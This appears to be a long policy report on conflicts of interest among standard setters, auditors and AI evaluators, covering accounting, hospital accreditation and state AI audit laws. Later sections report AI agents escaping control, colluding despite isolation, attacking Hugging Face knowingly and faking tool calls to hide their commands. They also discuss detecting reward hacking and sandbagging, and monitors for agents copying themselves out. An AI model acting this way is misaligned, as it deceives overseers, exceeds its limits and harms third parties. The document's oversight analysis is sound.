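Business interests have affected the criteria in at least one documented case. The American rating agency Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle a lawsuit in which the Justice Department claimed that its relationships with investment banks had influenced its ratings. In the agreed statement of facts, the agency acknowledged that it had tested and introduced updates to its model for rating complex debt securities, which acted as the standard here, based partly on how they would affect its business with the issuers. But most of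 the income at stake came from ratings, so a ban on selling advice would have left the pressure in place.

### The Joint Commission and its consultants

The Joint Commission, an American nonprofit, has much the same mix of roles as some AI standard setters. It writes standards for hospitals, inspects hospitals against them and accredits those that comply. Accreditation generally counts as proof that a hospital meets most of the conditions for payment by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people. Since 1986, the Joint Commission has also had an affiliate, now called Joint Commission Resources, that sells hospitals advice on meeting its standards.

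GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006) examined this relationship at the request of two members of Congress. In 2005, the Joint Commission accredited 4,365 hospitals, and the affiliate had 903 hospital clients. The Joint Commission could appoint and remove the affiliate's directors and had to approve its budget. The affiliate paid royalties of 4.75% to 9.5% of gross sales for the right to publish the Joint Commission's materials, and in 2004 it also transferred $3.2 million in surplus assets to the Joint Commission.

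The Joint Commission and its consulting affiliate had a firewall from 1987 and strengthened it after 2003. The affiliate's consultants worked in separate offices with their own telephone and computer systems, and could not tell the Joint Commission which hospitals were their clients. If inspectors arrived while a consultant was at a hospital, the consultant had to leave immediately. Until January 2004, however, some of the Joint Commission's inspectors also worked for the affiliate as consultants.

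None of the 25 staff members GAO interviewed knew of anyone suggesting that buying advice would affect accreditation. A consulting firm that reviewed the firewall in 2005 found only minor breaches, such as a shared computer folder that some of the affiliate's publishing and education staff could access. The firm did not certify that the firewall protected accreditation, because there were no established guidelines for such a review.

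This firewall was meant to stop the two organisations from sharing information about particular hospitals, so it could not prevent the Joint Commission from writing standards that brought the affiliate work. The affiliate publishes the accreditation manuals and teaches courses on changes to the standards, so a revision can increase its sales and the Joint Commission's royalties. GAO examined how the two organisations handled information, but not whether this income influenced the standards.

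The Senate Finance Committee (2006) asked about the relationship in the same year. Its letter quoted the affiliate, which had called an accreditation process introduced in 2004 "a complete paradigm shift". Such a large change gives hospitals a reason to buy training. But the new process also brought in unannounced inspections, which make last-minute preparation less useful, so the change is weak evidence that the Joint Commission was trying to create work for consultants.

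The number of requirements is equally ambiguous evidence. In 2025, the Joint Commission announced that it would remove 714 requirements from its hospital programme. Having so many to remove fits the suspicion that a standard setter with a consulting affiliate lets requirements accumulate, but deciding to remove them does not.

### New limits on hospital accreditors

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, proposed limits on accreditors' consulting in February 2024. The final rule, published on 16 June 2026, takes effect a year later. CMS (2026) says that accreditors often sell consulting to facilities just before inspecting them, and that this could compromise the inspections.

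Some accreditors replied that their firewalls were sufficient, and one cited GAO's review as support. CMS disagreed in *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), arguing that even if a firewall keeps inspectors from knowing about the consulting, the conflict may affect the final accreditation decision. CMS also worries that an accreditor might overlook a client's faults to make its consulting appear effective.

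ACHC's *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), a summary by another accreditor, sets out the limits. An accreditor may not sell consulting to a facility before completing its first inspection there, during the last 12 months of an accreditation cycle, or in response to a complaint it has received about the facility. Since most cycles last three years, an accreditor still has about two years to advise a hospital that it will inspect again, so the limits delay self-review but do not prevent it.

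The rule also affects the standards themselves, but it protects better against lenient standards than against complicated ones. Accreditors must include at least the wording of the relevant Medicare requirements, so their standards cannot be more lenient than Medicare's own rules. But they may add requirements, and they appear free to sell general courses about their standards, because the rule defines consulting as a review of a particular facility, such as a mock inspection followed by a written report. ACHC has asked for confirmation that the limits apply only to services of this kind.

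The Joint Commission now has a role in AI as well. It announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies (Joint Commission, 2025). The partners planned to develop guidance, tools and a certification.

Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the Coalition released a set of playbooks and the Joint Commission launched the certification the following week. The certificate covers how hospitals and health systems govern and monitor their use of AI. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out that it does not cover individual AI products, and describes the playbooks as a practical guide for organisations seeking the certificate. A network in New Jersey was the first health system to earn the certificate, according to Hackensack Meridian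 Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026).

Some of the Coalition's members may therefore help shape guidance for a certificate that they, or their customers, will want. The new federal limits probably do not apply to advice on this certificate, because they concern Medicare accreditation. There is no evidence so far that anyone has bent the AI criteria to increase sales, though nobody appears to have investigated this.

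### Advisers and raters that serve investors

Proxy advisers recommend how investors should vote at companies' annual meetings on matters such as directors and execut, pay. Their voting guidelines work rather like a standard, because companies design their pay plans with them in mind. The largest adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), has a subsidiary that sells companies advice on pay and governance. A firewall separates the subsidiary from the staff who write voting recommendations.

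ISS's scoring of plans to pay staff in shares shows how a complex standard can attract customers. ISS scores each plan on several weighted factors, and its subsidiary helps companies estimate their score, for a fee, before they put a plan to a vote. This doesn't prove that ISS made the scoring complex to sell advice, since a simpler rule might miss important differences between plans. Investors also pay ISS for its recommendations and could leave if its guidelines became too easy on companies.

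*Outsourcing Corporate Governance* (Li, 2018) found that ISS's recommendations became less favourable to managers after a competitor, Glass Lewis, entered the market. This suggests that ISS had been somewhat lenient and that competition made it stricter. But the finding covers only ISS's recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the consulting business influenced the guidelines.

Environmental and social raters score companies on matters such as carbon emissions and the treatment of workers, using methods they design themselves. EU Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026, prohibits a rater from also selling consulting, audits or credit ratings through the same legal entity. A rater may itself provide some other services, such as financial benchmarks, if it keeps them separate and manages the conflicts.

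The EU does not require separate ownership, so a rater's sister company may still sell the consulting. The regulation makes raters publish information about their methods but lets them choose those methods. Publication could therefore reveal a method that favours a sister company's clients, but would not necessarily stop the rater from using it. The separation rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effects.

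### Standard setters that gave up other roles

Until 1973, a board of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, wrote the country's accounting standards. Its part-time members kept their other jobs, many at large accounting firms, so they could vote on rules that affected their own clients. Critics also thought the board was too slow, and accountants feared the government would take over its work. A committee led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, recommended a new organisation, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Its seven members worked full-time and had to cut their ties with former employers.

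The AICPA kept control of auditing standards for another three decades. After Enron, Congress gave the PCAOB the power to set them for public companies. The new board adopted the AICPA's existing auditing standards in 2003, so the rules stayed the same at first.

In 2004, the PCAOB wrote a standard on auditing companies' financial controls. Many companies complained that it was too expensive to follow, and the PCAOB replaced it in 2007 with a shorter and more flexible one. The PCAOB sells neither audits nor advice, so a standard can become burdensome even if its author doesn't profit from the burden.

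The U.S. Green Building Council wrote the LEED green-building standard, trained building professionals and certified projects. It helped create a separate organisation, now called Green Business Certification Inc., to run professional exams and, from 2008, certify buildings. One reason was that accreditation rules for professional exams require some distance between those who teach candidates and those who test them. The separation was limited, though, since the same person has served as chief executive of both organisations.

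UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, wrote safety standards and tested products against them for more than a century. As its testing business grew, UL moved that business into a for-profit company in 2012. It later placed standards and research in separate nonprofits, and the testing company, UL Solutions, went public in 2024.

UL Standards & Engagement, the nonprofit that writes the standards, sold more than $900 million of shares in UL Solutions when the company went public, but kept control of it. The nonprofit may therefore still benefit financially when more companies pay for tests. Outside labs can also test products against UL's standards, which limits how much UL Solutions would gain from a longer or more demanding standard.

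Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these four separations led to better standards. Researchers can check a credit rating against later defaults, but a standard has no equally simple measure of success. The separations also coincided with other changes, most obviously when the PCAOB began inspecting auditors just as it took over auditing standards.

It is unknown whether selling services usually makes standards lenient, complex or biased towards the standard setter's products, or how large the effect is. A useful study would compare standards from before and after the standard setter started selling advice. Independent experts who did not know which version came first could judge how clear each requirement was and how much it would reduce risk. Researchers could also track accidents or failures at certified companies. No such study seems to exist for AI standards, hospital standards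 or the other examples here.

### An AI standards body that sells nothing else

A separate AI standards body could be modeled on the FASB. It would write criteria, publish them for free and revise them. It would not sell audits, certificates, advice, training, testing software or insurance. Its board members would work full-time and give up any jobs or shares in AI developers, audit firms and companies that sell AI safety tools. Outside experts could advise the board, but its members would vote in public and publish their reasons.

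Auditors' anonymised results could show the body how its requirements worked in practice. Technical tests would be harder to arrange. If the body published every test, developers could train their models to pass, but if it kept the tests secret, it would have to run them itself and so become a testing organisation. The standard could instead specify what a test must measure and how reliable it must be. Several independent labs could then design their own versions, and the body could compare their results on the same AI system.

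The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, already does some of this work. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is free and voluntary, and the agency doesn't sell certificates or advice on following it. But the framework offers general guidance instead of criteria that a company can pass or fail. A government agency is also vulnerable to politicians who dislike what it publishes.

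Every way of funding a separate body creates some pressure of its own.

| Source of funding | Possible influence on the standard |
|---|---|
| Sales of standards | The body has a reason to publish more documents and restrict free access |
| Membership fees | Large members can threaten to leave |
| Government grants | Politicians can cut the budget after an unwelcome decision |
| A compulsory levy | Developers can lobby over who runs the body and how much it may spend |
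| An endowment | Donors may choose the first leaders, who then have little need to listen to anyone |

Like a fund that pays auditors, a levy would have to be compulsory, because developers could otherwise threaten to stop paying over a requirement they disliked. The FASB, which sets American accounting standards, originally relied on contributions from accountants and companies and on sales of its publications. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced the contributions with a compulsory fee on public companies, like the one that funds the PCAOB. UL's case suggests that a setter that already owns a valuable testing business could instead sell all of it and live off the proceeds, which would end its financial interest in tests.

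Secure funding would not remove the interests of the people who write the criteria. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members on the European committee drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies. The committee sells nothing, but a consultancy that helps draft a requirement may later sell advice on meeting it.

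Industry influence can make standards stricter as well as more lenient. In the United States, critics worry that professional associations push college accreditors to demand longer or more expensive training than students need. CHEA (2026), an association of American colleges and universities, describes draft rules that would stop accreditors from sharing staff, offices or computer systems with affiliated associations. The Department of Education has since proposed ending earlier exceptions that allowed such sharing. Large AI developers might similarly support requirements that smaller competitors could not afford.

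There is some evidence that standard setters' backgrounds affect the standards they write. Abigail Allen and Karthik Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, studied the FASB, whose members had cut their ties with former employers. Members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that made accounts more relevant but less reliable, partly because they favoured reporting assets at current market values. They may have sincerely believed in this approach, but leaving a job does not remove the assumptions learned there.

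Medical guidelines provide a closer test of financial interests. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined four studies covering 86 guidelines. Guidelines whose authors had financial ties to drug or device companies were 26% more likely to recommend the companies' products, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect or a small effect in the other direction. The ties were to companies whose products the guidelines discussed, so the result is only weak evidence about authors who sell advice on following a guideline.

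Excluding everyone with industry experience would leave an AI standards body short of knowledge about how companies build and attack these systems. The procurement exception suggests a compromise, in which industry experts draft and explain technical requirements while people with no stake in the result decide what to adopt. The board would also need its own technical staff, because otherwise its members could only choose between proposals from experts whose employers or clients will have to meet the standard.

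## How far the evidence carries over to AI

Researchers who studied company auditors had thousands of audits to compare, accounting rules settled over decades, and a public record of errors discovered later. Little of this exists yet for audits of AI developers. Some of the differences make the auditors' conflicts of interest worse, a few make them milder, and others mainly make the harm harder to measure.

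### Few clients

The studies that found no harm from large clients looked at auditors with many clients. In Reynolds and Francis's sample, the average client made up about 8% of the local office that audited it. An auditor of frontier developers would depend far more on each client. Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If an auditor had only those four clients and they paid equal fees, each would supply 25% of its income.

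The international ethics code for accountants sets a warning level of 15% for the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one public-interest company, such as a listed company or bank. An auditor with fewer than seven clients paying equal fees needs other income to stay below that level. The figures in the table are based on each developer paying the auditor $5 million a year.

| Frontier clients | Each client's share with no other income | Other income needed to bring each below 15% |
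|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | More than $13.3 million |
| 5 | 20% | More than $8.3 million |
| 6 | 16.7% | More than $3.3 million |
| 7 | 14.3% | None |

Brundage and colleagues point out that selling other services can make an auditor less dependent on any one developer. An auditor with five frontier clients could bring each client's share of its revenue below 15% by building a consulting business worth $9 million a year.

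Whether consulting income makes an auditor more independent depends on who buys the consulting. If the five developers it audits buy equal amounts, each still supplies 20% of the auditor's income and has more business to take away. If hospitals and banks that use AI buy it instead, each developer's share falls to 14.7%. A ban on selling consulting to audit clients would therefore still let the auditor reduce its dependence on each developer. Audit quality may suffer, though, since Beardsley and colleagues found worse audits in accounting offices that put more emphasis on other services.

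An auditor with few clients also has less reason to protect its reputation. The large accounting firm in the earlier example had 300 other clients and risked losing $60 million if a scandal drove away a tenth of them. Suppose an AI auditor has four other clients, worth $2 million each. In such a small field, all four would hear about a scandal, but if they all left, the auditor would lose only $8 million. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost of silence is $0.8 million, less than the $1 million the auditor could expect to lose by reporting the problem. Lawsuits or penalties could make silence cost more than reporting.

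Relying on a few clients makes the conflict worse. The reassuring findings about large clients in company auditing are weak evidence about an auditor that gets a fifth or a quarter of its income from each client.

### Errors that stay hidden

When a company restates its accounts, investors learn that its auditor approved wrong figures. AI evaluation has no equivalent. If an evaluator reports that a model rarely deceives its users, and six months later the model deceives many of them, the evaluator may have been lenient, or the developer may have updated the model after the test.

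An evaluator may also miss a dangerous flaw because it had too little time or information. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators seldom get more than a few weeks to examine a model and often get only days. Evaluators rarely, if ever, see the model's training data. These limits make it hard to tell whether a conflict of interest contributed to a missed flaw.

Leniency is also harder to identify when there is no agreed pass mark. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. An evaluator deciding whether a risk is "low" has much more room for judgement than an accountant applying a rule about whether a sale belongs in this year's revenue. The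 experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that people use such room in favour of whoever they are working for. Unsettled criteria therefore probably increase the bias as well as making it harder to detect.

No regulator yet routinely re-checks AI audits. This is a serious gap, because some of the best evidence from company auditing is about inspection. Auditors whom American inspectors could visit gave more warnings than auditors who followed the same rules without inspection, and re-checks were part of the reform that worked in Gujarat.

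Outsiders can check some of an auditor's work on released AI products, which they can't do with a company's books. Anyone with an account can try to make a public chatbot misbehave. If a certifier passes a customer service agent that readily reveals other customers' addresses, an ordinary user may find out within days. This makes the conflict of interest milder for audits of public products, but not for audits of models that developers use only internally or of claims about a company's security and management.

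Re-checks may become cheaper as AI systems get better at reading one another's records. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on transcripts that human reviewers had labelled. When they allowed the models to wrongly flag 5% of the harmless transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

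If a regulator re-checked 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contained sandbagging, the AI auditor would at those rates flag about 16 of the 20, plus 49 harmless transcripts. A person could read all 65. The regulator would miss about four cases, but it would learn roughly how common the behaviour was and whether the original auditor had overlooked most of it. Hall and Thompson likewise conclude that the method is better for estimating how often agents misbehave than for catching every case.

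### An investigation that depended on OpenAI

An assessor that takes no fees can still need a developer's goodwill. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside researchers published reports on the attack on 26 August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

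Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, in line with METR's policy, but they depended on the company in other ways:

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates under investigation. The agreement left out its safeguards, its own inquiry and its plans to fix the problem.
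- **Evidence.** The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- **Computing.** They used about $400,000 of free credits to run an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped them read the transcripts.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work.

The investigators used up the credits on the job, so the credits were not income. But the work needed a lot of computing power, and OpenAI controlled how fast the investigators could use it. Hall and Thompson recount that OpenAI raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) A developer that disliked where an inquiry was heading could slow it by refusing to raise the limit.

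Using OpenAI's model also created something like self-review. GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5% of the agents in the incident and then helped analyse their actions. Wijk and colleagues warn that its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agent being studied, and may have been too charitable. They could not query the unreleased model that ran the other 95% or so, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

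Despite this, the investigators published embarrassing findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead anyway. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked tool calls, so the record showed one command while the agent ran another.

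The investigators also got better evidence over time. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It invited the team back twice and eventually added 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team traced a random sample of 100 messages to check for gaps, and estimated that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

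This is good evidence that an assessor can depend on a developer and still report bad news. It is an easy case in one respect, though. OpenAI had already discussed the incident at a security conference, so the assessor's silence would have protected the company less than if outsiders had not known about the problem.

### Reviews that Anthropic could veto

METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to that harder case. Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its own models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

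In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were more critical in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

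Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments, and none to their conclusions. Anthropic's public report alone would have given readers too favorable a view of its monitoring, and METR told readers this with Anthropic's permission.

A few published reviews are limited evidence. Outsiders don't see the reviews that a developer vetoes, so they can't work out how often it would tolerate criticism like this. METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times. That conclusion may have been right, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back may also find it easier to criticise a developer's evidence than to call its models dangerous. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further. It again accepted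 that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Its other evaluators include Accenture, a large consulting company, so the older worry that selling advice compromises an evaluator's judgment may return even where the evaluators work inside the developer.

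Deeper access has made METR's work harder for outsiders to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, and METR was at least free to disclose that the redactions mattered. Company auditors' working papers are also confidential, but government-backed inspectors can read them, and no one has that role for METR's evidence.

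Dependence on access is milder than dependence on fees in one way, because METR has no partners who earn bonuses for keeping Anthropic happy. But it is worse in another, because an accounting firm can replace the income from a lost client, while only Anthropic can let METR study Anthropic's unreleased models. Dependence on access is also much harder to measure. Researchers could compare auditors' fees with audit quality because American companies had to disclose the fees, but there is no similar figure for how much an evaluator wants access to the next model.

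### Donors, friends and former employers

Nonprofits that refuse developers' fees have to find money elsewhere. Bak-Coleman argues that much of it comes indirectly from the AI industry, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators. People also move between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for a charity that funds AI safety. Rajiv Dattani, the AIUC co-founder, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.

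In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks staff to imagine publishing the full details of every potential conflict and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks an outsider would, and suggests picturing the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures".

The comparison is persuasive about independence in appearance but is weaker evidence about independence in fact, since Bak-Coleman doesn't identify an assessment that a donor or former employer changed. The direction of any bias is also uncertain. A donor with shares in an AI company may profit from reassuring results, but many of these donors give money because they believe AI could be catastrophic, and an evaluator that depends on them may have a reason to find something alarming. Donor funding is therefore probably a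 milder cause of leniency than client fees.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of the donors have moved their investments into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the problem is structural, whatever any individual has done. Two months earlier, Cotra had offered a different defence, arguing that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge the conclusions for themselves, and it becomes harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She accepts that outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie outright.

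Publication is a good defence of the Hugging Face investigation, which explained its methods and their weaknesses at length. It is a weaker defence of the November assessment of Anthropic, because the most useful evidence is secret. Publication also cannot show which questions an evaluator chose not to ask.

Personal ties raise a similar problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, credits METR's candour but argues that METR itself would probably have to withdraw if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet accountants' standards of independence. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic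 can take away any authority METR has over it.

An accounting firm can usually replace a conflicted auditor with a colleague, but AI evaluators have far fewer people to choose from. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. If a developer hired four people from a 20-person evaluator, the evaluator would lose a fifth of its staff, and the remaining staff might wonder whether they would get offers too.

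Many of the available experts also own shares in the developers they would examine, often because they used to work there, and shares in a private company can be difficult to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Someone who had recently left a developer could still work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor. These rules are looser than the ones accountants follow, and the lead auditor would face the difficult task of deciding how far to trust a specialist who would lose money if the audit went badly for the developer.

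## What AI audit rules forbid and what they allow

Illinois and California both passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Older rules already covered certifiers and the EU's official assessors of high-risk AI, and evaluators have a voluntary standard. There is also a draft federal law, and the White House has an accord with six AI companies. All of these call for independence, but they differ considerably on whether an auditor may sell advice, and they barely address who writes the standard.

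An invented firm, Quill, makes the differences easier to see. It has four lines of business:

- It writes a safety standard for developers of frontier AI models.
- It prepares developers for the standard. For $2 million, its consultants draft a developer's risk assessment procedure and design its safety tests.
- It audits developers against the standard for $5 million a year.
- It advises a developer called Rowan on office leases for $4 million a year.

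Rowan also buys the preparation and the audit. The preparation leads to self-review, because Quill's auditors will examine a procedure their colleagues drafted. The leases are unrelated to AI safety, but Quill could lose another $4 million a year from them if it upsets Rowan.

### Illinois

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with SB 315, the state's AI safety law. These are developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

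Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either of them has "a financial interest in the other party". The section allows the developer to pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.

The Act does not define "financial interest". If Quill owned shares in Rowan, it would clearly have one, but it is less clear whether the lease contract counts. On a narrow reading, the term covers only stakes such as shares and loans. The next sentence of the Act supports this reading, because it lets a developer pay a third party "for its services" and does not limit those services to auditing. On a broad reading, a firm that earns $4 million a year from Rowan's leases has a financial interest in Rowan.

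The narrow reading seems more natural, so Quill could probably keep the lease contract, though a court might disagree. According to StateScoop, the governor's office described the auditors as having no financial conflicts of interest. That description fits the broad reading better, but a press statement cannot change the text. The law firm Cooley's guide, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), refers to "specified conflicts of interest" but does not settle which reading is correct.

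The preparation work could conflict with a different requirement, that audits be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, those standards require independence, and a court might decide that a firm cannot independently audit a procedure it drafted. However, the Act doesn't name any particular auditing standards, and there is no agreed set for frontier AI yet.

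The rule on payment is broad enough to cover a promise of lease work in return for a clean report. But Rowan doesn't need to promise anything, because it can take its leases elsewhere after a harsh audit or hire a different auditor the following year. The Illinois rule therefore does little to reduce q, the chance that an unfavorable report loses the client, in the earlier inequality q(A + N) > dL.

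Individual auditors face a weaker rule than their firms. The audit report must name everyone who worked on the audit and describe any conflicts of interest they have, but the Act does not expressly bar people with conflicts from taking part. An expert who left Rowan but kept some shares in it could apparently join the audit team if the report disclosed the shares. The Act also does not clearly cover a founder's personal investments. If one of Rowan's founders owned part of Quill, Rowan itself might still have no financial interest in its auditor.

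Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The conflict rule forbids the developer to hire a conflicted auditor but doesn't forbid the auditor to accept the job, so Rowan would presumably pay the penalty, not Quill.

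The attorney general may also find it hard to tell whether an audit was lenient. Rowan can redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety before sending it to the state, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. Rowan can also stop the auditor from copying or keeping documents.

### California

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Unlike Illinois, California does not require frontier developers to have independent audits, so for now the law would apply to Quill only if Rowan chose to have one.

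Under the law, a registered auditor may not evaluate its own work, including anything it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee". Quill therefore could not audit the procedure and tests it created for Rowan, even if Rowan still relied on them five years later. The ban has no time limit, unlike the two-year wait that certifiers use after a related body has advised a client.

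The word "materially" leaves some room for argument. A one-day class on what the standard requires would not make Quill the designer of Rowan's procedure. It is less clear whether Quill's consultants could rewrite a third of a draft that Rowan wrote, because the law does not specify how much help is allowed.

Auditors could run into this problem even without selling advice. For each fault they find, the law requires them, where appropriate, to describe measures that would reasonably fix it. If Rowan follows Quill's suggestion, Quill will review the result the next year. The legislature can hardly have meant each audit to disqualify the auditor from the next one, so describing a fix probably does not count as designing it. Regulations could clarify the difference.

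The lease contract comes under a more general rule. An auditor may not audit a company if any tie to that company, financial or otherwise, would "reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie, but the law makes no similar exception for other income. A $4 million-a-year advice contract alongside a $5 million audit would be hard to defend, while a $40,000 contract probably would not matter. The law sets no numerical limit like the EU's 70% cap on non-audit fees, but the state agency that runs the registry could add one, since it can adopt further independence standards.

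AB 1405 also restricts movement between auditors and the companies they audit. People may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. An auditor may not assign to an audit anyone who worked for the company on the matters under audit during the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company, but the final law does not, so a member of Quill's team could accept a job at Rowan the day after the audit ended.

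#### The exemption for accountants

The law treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting all these independence standards if they follow their own professional rules, including California's accountancy law, the AICPA's code of conduct and its standards for this kind of work. Those rules also require independence and treat self-review as a threat to it, which limits the exemption.

But the AICPA's code often allows an accountant to advise a client when the client's managers make the decisions and take responsibility for the results. If Quill were an accounting firm, it would matter which services the code prohibits and whether Rowan's managers had really been in charge, as well as whether Quill had materially designed Rowan's tests. If the state agency concluded that an accountant had broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy would investigate.

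The AICPA's code sets the independence rules for some AI auditors in California, and the AICPA also promotes its joint AI assurance offering with AIUC. This gives it a commercial interest in how the code treats AI work. There is no evidence that this interest has influenced the code, much of which is older than the AI audit market.

### The federal draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, proposed by US Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would create a national system of independent verification organisations. It is an unnumbered discussion draft dated 2 June and has no legal force. Under section 112, a large developer would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year of enactment and every six months afterwards. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would issue the licences.

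The draft leaves most of the rules on conflicts to future regulations. Those regulations would require verifiers to report their funding and revenue, and would have to ensure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This test could be very strict because it covers the whole industry, not just the developer under audit. Quill might fail it because all its income comes from AI developers. A firm that did nothing but audit AI developers might also fail, unless the regulations treated audit fees differently from other income.

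The verifier would also help correct the faults it found. To get a licence, it would need a procedure for prescribing fixes and checking that the developer had made them. After each audit, it would give a signed opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate.

Suppose Quill finds that Rowan's monitoring would not detect an AI agent copying itself to an outside computer. Quill recommends a particular detector, Rowan installs it, and Quill then has to judge whether it is good enough. If the detector doesn't work, Quill has to criticise its own recommendation. Quill may still be the best choice to check the fix, because it found the fault. It could reduce the conflict by specifying the result it wants, such as detecting 95% of copying attempts, and letting Rowan choose the method.

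Some provisions in the draft could make verifiers more careful. The director could order additional audits to reproduce earlier findings, much like the re-checks in Gujarat, although the developer would apparently hire the auditor for these too. The director would also have to revoke a verifier's licence after finding that models it had verified did not limit catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and the verifier could then lose all its clients.

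Another provision, by contrast, protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of property but injured nobody, the victims could not sue the verifier.

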